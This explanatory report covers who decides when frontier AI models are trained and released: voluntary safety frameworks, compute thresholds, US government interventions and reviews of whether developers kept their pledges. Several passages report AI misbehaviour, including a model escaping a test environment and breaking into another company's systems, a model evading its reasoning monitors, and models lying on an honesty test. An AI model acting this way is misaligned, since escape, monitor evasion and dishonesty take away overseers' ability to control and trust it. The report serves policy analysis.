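# Voluntary commitments and binding law: who decides the order in which advanced AI systems are built and released

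## What does it mean to set the order in which AI systems are built and released?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Only a few companies, called developers here, train such models, including Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google. A model goes through several stages between the plan to train it and its use by the public, and at each stage somebody can let it go ahead or hold it back. Together, those decisions set the order in which advanced AI arrives: which systems come first, who may use them, and what protections exist by then.

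Developers mostly decide the order in which AI systems are built and released. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software in US courts to the promises of AI companies, and called those promises the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. But governments have started to intervene, and in 2026 the US government did so abruptly.

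### Where someone can say "not yet"

The earliest point is the start of a large training run. Training means feeding a model data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) pointed out that the most capable systems take months to train and tie up much of a company's computing power. A developer therefore plans a run well ahead, and it also decides whether to begin. Belfield sketched how regulators might get involved at this point. Companies would first give notice of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance, as rocket launches do. No US law requires that approval today. A developer that changes its mind can stop a run halfway, or delete the finished weights, and lose little but money and time.

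The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which can last for months without outsiders knowing. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the November model scored well above the company's best public one. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed another case, an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. He did not know why the company had withheld it, but suggested that it might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. A company can cut off its staff's access to a model at once, but it cannot easily take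 back the code and research the model has already produced.

A developer may then open the model to selected partners. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak, both aimed at cybersecurity. Until mid-2026 the two companies chose the partners. In July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to decide which organisations got access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, so it is disputed who makes this decision. The developer can easily withdraw access, since it has a list of the partners and can close their accounts.

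To release a model publicly, a developer usually runs it on its own or rented servers, and customers send it requests. The developer picks the release date, and some developers now let officials test their models first. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

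The best test so far of whether anyone can reverse a public release came a month later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an account by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, with extra restrictions on cybersecurity questions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, put the worldwide outage at 18 days. A hosted release can therefore be reversed,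 but doing so disrupts everyone who has started to rely on it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later shut the model off, because anyone can download, copy and alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer alone decides whether to publish, and the US government has deliberately stayed out of that decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review framework the White House agreed with companies in August 2026 covers only closed models, whose weights stay private, and disclaims any restriction on open models once they are released. The review therefore applies only to releases that a company could undo.

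Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer did not choose it. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. A developer that wants to control a later stage of release has to secure the weights from the start.

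### What has to come before what

People who argue about the order of AI development often mean different things by it.

Some people mean that safeguards should come before capabilities, so a developer should not build or use a more powerful system until it can control one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and described AI systems improving themselves without human oversight as the danger that such limits should prevent.

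Others mean the order in which different users get access to the same technology. Mythos is the clearest example. From April 2026, Anthropic restricted it to organisations that manage critical infrastructure. In June, according to the newsletter aicentral, the company added safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) to the same underlying model and sold it to the public as Fable 5.

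A third meaning concerns the order in which whole technologies are developed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. There are too many independent powers and too little surveillance for a watertight ban, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence. He proposed trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, and called this policy differential technological development. Under this policy, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons. Defences against hostile nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers have offensive nanotechnology, because a technology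 that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

People who accept Bostrom's argument for sequencing technologies can still disagree about where AI belongs in the sequence, so the argument does not by itself favour slowing AI. Bostrom counted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of humans, among the technologies worth having early because it could help with the other dangers, though he accepted that it carried dangers of its own.

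Some technologies are both protective and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral", unless responsible parties get them first. Anthropic applied roughly this reasoning in Project Glasswing, giving some users access before others to try to make a neutral tool defensive for a few months. The plan works only if defenders use the head start to make repairs and no attacker obtains a comparable model in the meantime.

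### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

In this report, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires and that the developer can change. A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report something, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. A gate is a step that a developer must pass before training, internal deployment or release, and it is mandatory when the law requires it.

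Some laws can stop an AI system from being built or released, and others cannot. The same is true of voluntary promises, so these instruments cannot be ranked from weak to strong just by whether they are legally binding.

| | Discloses | Stops or delays |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Anthropic's publication of its loss curve, December 2026 | US government review of up to 30 days before release, under the framework of August 2026 |
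| **Binding** | Duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations, US executive order of October 2023 | Export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

Anthropic published its loss curve voluntarily, and publishing it does not delay any release. The executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about very large training runs, describe how they protected the weights and hand over the results of safety tests. But a company that reported alarming results could have released the model the next day without breaking the order. Rost's criteria also treat disclosure and control separately. One is whether outsiders receive information and can demand answers, and another is whether anyone outside has the authority to correct or halt the system.

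The voluntary review can delay a release, which the compulsory report could not do. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. The review originated in an executive order of 2 June 2026 and has no statutory basis. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the order as authority for any mandatory licence or permit.

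It is debatable whether "voluntary" is still the right word. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June directive effectively turned the framework into licensing, because every developer has now seen what the government can do to a released model. This is a persuasive description of the pressure on companies, but it does not move the framework to the bottom row. A company that refused the review would risk a government reaction, but it would not break any law.

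The directive was binding and stopped two models, but it arrived three days after the release, too late to act as a gate. It worked like one afterwards, because Anthropic had to wait until 26 June for the government to let it give Mythos 5 back to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

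### Why laws count training compute

A law that applies only to the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. Belfield noted that developers often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Legislators have therefore settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as an indirect measure of what it can do.

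Training compute is measured as a total number of operations, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip then common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. The US order of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks.

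Heim and Koessler listed several reasons for regulators to use training compute as a threshold. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. A company can estimate the figure before a run begins, and the data centre's owner can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, small firms are also unlikely to reach the threshold.

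Compute is not a measure of danger, and defenders of compute thresholds do not claim it is. Heim and Koessler wanted to use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may proceed. On that view, a compute threshold can trigger a disclosure duty or an evaluation, but the decision to allow the activity would have to rest on a more direct measure of risk.

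A compute threshold is becoming less reliable even as a filter. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute while adding little to the count. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That may well be right, in which case the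 threshold would still catch the strongest models but miss those just below them, which were themselves the frontier a few months earlier.

Pretraining loss, the measure in Pachocki's proposal, would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It would therefore miss improvements from that stage.

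### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies promise the White House that they will test their models before release.
- **October 2023:** A US executive order requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos and withholds it from the public.
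- **2 June 2026:** President Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release.
- **12 June 2026:** An export-control directive leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on self-policing that Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.
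- **4 December 2026:** Anthropic publishes its loss curve in answer to OpenAI's proposal for common limits.

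## How does a developer's promise to wait work?

A promise to wait is usually an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will not go further until stated safeguards are in place. Developers publish these commitments in safety frameworks, which set out how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

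A conditional promise lets a developer keep working without slowing down while its models are harmless. Whether the developer has to wait depends on how it defines the condition and who judges whether a model has met it.

### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic's policy of 2023 to 2025 is the clearest example of how a promise to wait works, but the company dropped its general promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

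Anthropic began by naming threats, such as a model helping someone with basic technical training, like an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. It set the capability threshold at the point where that help became significant. OpenAI chooses threats using a list of criteria. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger must be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. It must also be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2025, OpenAI decided that political persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it out of the framework, so no level of persuasive ability now triggers a wait under that policy.

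Anthropic then tied each threshold to a set of protections, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its early models needed only ASL-2. A model past the weapons threshold needed ASL-3, which combined a deployment standard against misuse by customers with a security standard against theft of the weights. If the company could not provide the protections in time, it would pause training and release, subject to an exception about competitors. The commitment to pause fixed the order, because without it the policy would only have been a plan to add protections at some point.

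Next, the developer has to test often enough to notice a model approaching the threshold. The 2023 version called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method is twice as efficient, each operation used to train a model with it counts as two. The three-month limit was there because a finished model can still improve, for example when its developer gives it new tools.

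The policy also included a safety margin. Anthropic intended its tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and still be only two thirds of the dangerous amount.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area around the sixfold margin, because it had no way to predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The October 2024 version of the policy kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and therefore weaker tests.

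Weak tests seriously weaken an if-then commitment, because a developer that fails to find an ability has no reason to wait. Anthropic found in a review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests and giving it the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

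#### From fixed tests to an argued case

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy relied heavily on tests specified in advance. For instance, Anthropic tested whether a model could work on its own by giving it tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It later replaced the listed tasks with ones it thought better, although on one reading of the policy it should have amended the text first.

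From October 2024, Anthropic instead had to explain in a Capability Report why a model had or had not reached a threshold, and in a Safeguards Report why the protections were sufficient. OpenAI adopted the same pair of reports in 2025. They resemble a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

An argued case can include evidence that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer may too. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the company's own research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

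Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether to approve a model. They then shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The record of their decision lets others check later who approved a model and on what evidence, but the people who approved it also ran the company that wanted to sell it.

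### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first switched on the ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

Before the release, Anthropic had run a trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. A good plan is still far from a working weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it decided to act as though the threshold had been reached. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

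This rule, that a developer must treat a threshold as crossed if it cannot show otherwise, served the purpose intended for the sixfold margin without requiring a forecast of how quickly abilities will grow. However, the developer must admit that its evidence is inconclusive, even when doing so may delay a product.

For the deployment half of ASL-3, Anthropic used classifiers to block requests and answers that could help someone make a weapon. It paid outsiders to look for ways around these filters, and it allowed exemptions for trusted users, such as scientists with a legitimate need. For the security half, it required more than one person to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the servers that held them. Weights are very large files, so under this limit a thief would need much longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

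The events came in this order:

1. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 protections, while its models still needed only ASL-2.
2. It trained Claude Opus 4 and tested versions of it during training.
3. On 14 May 2025 it amended the security standard, so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.
4. On 22 May it announced that the protections were active and released the model.

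The safeguards therefore came before public release but not before training, because the tests that triggered them under this policy needed a trained model. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to find an equally strong temporary substitute or hold the model back. It would also have had to stop training models of similar or greater ability until its security was strong enough.

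Anthropic did not have to pause, because the protections were ready on the day of release. The commitment to pause may still have mattered as a deadline. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this "forcing function" as a past success of the policy, and Anthropic had started work on the protections at least seven months before it needed them. But the amendment of 14 May points to a weakness, which is that Anthropic decided what counted as ASL-3 and could change the definition eight days before it had to meet it.

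### Which stage has to wait?

Anthropic's example concerned public release. Other frameworks attach their safeguards to different stages, and OpenAI's varies by threat as well.

OpenAI has two thresholds for a model's abilities: "High", which makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical", which creates an unprecedented danger. For High ability in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release. For High ability in cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. High ability in either area calls for stronger security while the model is still in development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

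The table compares OpenAI's framework with the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August).

| Developer | What triggers a safeguard | What has to wait | Who decides | Who may amend the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, applied in September 2026) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: release, and for cybersecurity also large-scale internal deployment. Critical: further development | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | OpenAI |
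| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels", including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | External release; for AI research abilities, also large-scale internal deployment | Google's internal governance bodies | Google |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack (high), or help that uniquely makes one possible (critical) | High: release. Critical: further development | Senior decision-makers at Meta | Meta |
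| xAI (August 2025) | Test scores, such as answering 1 in 20 or more restricted requests about weapons | Deployment | xAI | xAI |

Release is the only stage that all four frameworks cover, and training is the least protected. OpenAI and Meta promise to halt development only at their highest level, and xAI's numerical limits are conditions for deployment. OpenAI must test every frontier model before release, but it must test one partway through development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk at that point.

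xAI's limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, because they are numbers. They are also narrow. A model could refuse every request on the list and still help with a dangerous project that the list does not cover. Google's requirement is broader, since it calls for a detailed case that the risk is manageable, but Google then judges its own case.

The last column varies least, and the companies use the freedom it describes to change their policies. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI has written down part of its amendment procedure in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework that covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. Senior staff may propose changes to the companion document, and the legal department manages them. OpenAI presents material changes to a board committee and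 publishes them with its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders may learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect. When OpenAI (2026) released the companion document in May 2026, it confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

#### A threshold reached during development

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time, to a model called Astra. A model meets the cybersecurity threshold for this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model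 delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

Part of the slowdown came from a security incident rather than the if-then commitment. In July another OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued.

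OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had almost four weeks to prepare because its rule applied as soon as it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for a definite finding, it would have had two days.

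OpenAI set the condition for this commitment in 2025 but left much of the required response for later. The framework required the company to halt until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it didn't describe that standard. OpenAI worked out the requirements after Astra existed, while customers were waiting for it. This is understandable, because nobody in 2025 could have known exactly what such a model would need, but it gives the developer a great deal of discretion over how long the wait lasts.

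OpenAI's published results for Astra show how much discretion its Preparedness Framework leaves the company. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for the previous model. In another test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while the earlier model, running without its usual safeguards, did so 56% of the time. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to try. The framework doesn't state what refusal rate is high enough, or whether a model that can evade its monitors may be released. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized this gap the year before, objecting that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much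 of a commitment".

The threshold can be as hard to define as the safeguard. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is that AI has sped up progress to five times its 2024 pace and kept it there for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this would come too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress (seven months at five times the old pace is 35 months of progress). OpenAI could act earlier under its other test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that is even harder to measure. The same critique proposes a halt when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, with an independent body judging whether they can.

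OpenAI has since moved more of its promises to earlier stages. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it described a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and tests their behaviour before employees use them for ordinary work. OpenAI treats this internal use as a large increase in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The reviews take place whether or not a model reaches a capability threshold,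 so they are less vulnerable to a test that misses something.

### What companies promised governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test models more powerful than those already on the market, internally and with outside experts, before releasing them. Neither this pledge nor the executive order that followed in October set a level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back.

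That autumn the UK government published guidance describing a more demanding practice, in which developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had published its policy a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI followed with the first version of its framework in December. That version set a simpler limit than the current one. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

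In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies turned this practice into a shared pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

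The Seoul pledge covers development as well as deployment, so it applies earlier than most of the frameworks written to fulfil it. Taken literally, it requires a company to stop a training run once it sees that it could not control the resulting model, whether or not it planned to release it. OpenAI and Meta have a matching rule at their highest threshold. xAI limits deployment but does not clearly specify when it would stop development.

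Governments could offer input, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its safeguards met them. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. The pledge did not require new policies from companies that already had them. Reporting on its progress before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published five months before Seoul.

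## Have developers kept their promises?

Under the 2023 and 2024 pledges, each company judged its own compliance, and no official checked its judgment. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have since tried to check compliance, mostly using documents the companies publish. Some developers broke a promise, some had made promises too vague to break, and others rewrote a promise before it could constrain them. In a few cases, a promise changed the timing or form of a model's release.

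### What companies disclosed about the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first full review of the 2023 pledges. Sixteen companies had signed by then: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight commitments ranged from testing models and protecting their weights to labelling AI-generated images.

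The researchers split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. One is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and got nothing otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper acknowledges one source of funding, a Stanford fellowship held by Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers.

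The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper's detailed table gives an average of 23% because it lists Palantir with full marks for weight security, while the summary lists it among the zeros.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, where the average was 92%, but many earned those points because they made no image or sound models. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

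The commitment to test models before releasing them bears most directly on the order of release. Seven of the 16 companies had published evidence that they tested their models internally for dangerous behaviour. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered every danger the pledge listed.

These figures measure what companies disclose, which can differ a lot from what they do. A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe exactly how it guards its model weights. A point is also weak evidence of good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. Every company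 earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway.

Readers therefore cannot conclude from the 53% that companies broke nearly half their promises, or from OpenAI's 83% that it kept most of its own. The companies' defenders can reasonably say that a silent company may have complied, but they have no public evidence that it did, because the White House set up no way of checking.

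### Newer scorecards

Later reviews cover newer promises, and each of them measures something different.

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and questionnaire answers on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company and decided individually how to weight the indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

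Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still get a poor grade. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and does not name a funder on its index page. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly questioned whether OpenAI followed its own framework. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but they are the opinions of a panel whose members are mostly very worried about AI.

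*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only the text of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, G42 third with 24% and Cohere last with 8%. The standard is deliberately high, since a company that copied the best of its competitors' practices on every criterion would still score only 54%. A company that promised very little could also score low despite keeping its word.

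How companies rank depends heavily on the method. AI Lab Watch, which considers practice as well as documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to work out how harm could happen and to monitor a model after release.

METR compares frameworks without scoring them. It has some stake in their success because it originally proposed if-then commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test results, unlike most other companies. This makes it easier to tell when they break their promises, as xAI did.

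### Broken promises

Several Seoul signatories did not publish the safety framework due by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with no framework at the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That left 12 of 20 signatories with a full framework. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one.

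Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this broke Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google replied that the release was experimental and that the documentation would follow. This is a poor defence, because an experimental label does not make a widely available model any safer. Google published a card in April, about three weeks after people had started using the model. Publishing late is a smaller failure than never testing the model at all.

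xAI's record in 2025 was worse. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the framework that xAI published in February as a draft made up largely of placeholders. The fuller version arrived in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Between the two, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, although its draft had promised to share test results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company claimed to have tested the model internally. Nobody outside could check this.

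In its August framework, xAI set an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied in more than half of its answers on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the model was meant for writing code, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent, which acts on a user's computer, than in a chatbot. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had scored 49%.

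The MASK case is the most serious of these breaches because it concerns a model's release, while the others concern missing or late paperwork. xAI set a limit, measured a model that exceeded it by more than 20 percentage points, and released the model anyway. Outsiders noticed because the limit was a number and xAI published the score. A company with a vaguer rule could have done the same without anyone being able to prove it.

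### Promises too vague to break

Most frameworks have vaguer rules. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers concluded that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Three disputes from 2026 show what happens when someone tries.

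In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of leaving out the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework requires at this rating, and of breaking a new Californian law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability but, by Gallagher's account, also acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for it. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

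OpenAI's reading is hard to accept because if the safeguards depend on an ability the company cannot reliably measure, it can almost always conclude that it does not need them. No independent body was responsible for deciding which reading was right, so OpenAI released the model and the dispute continued.

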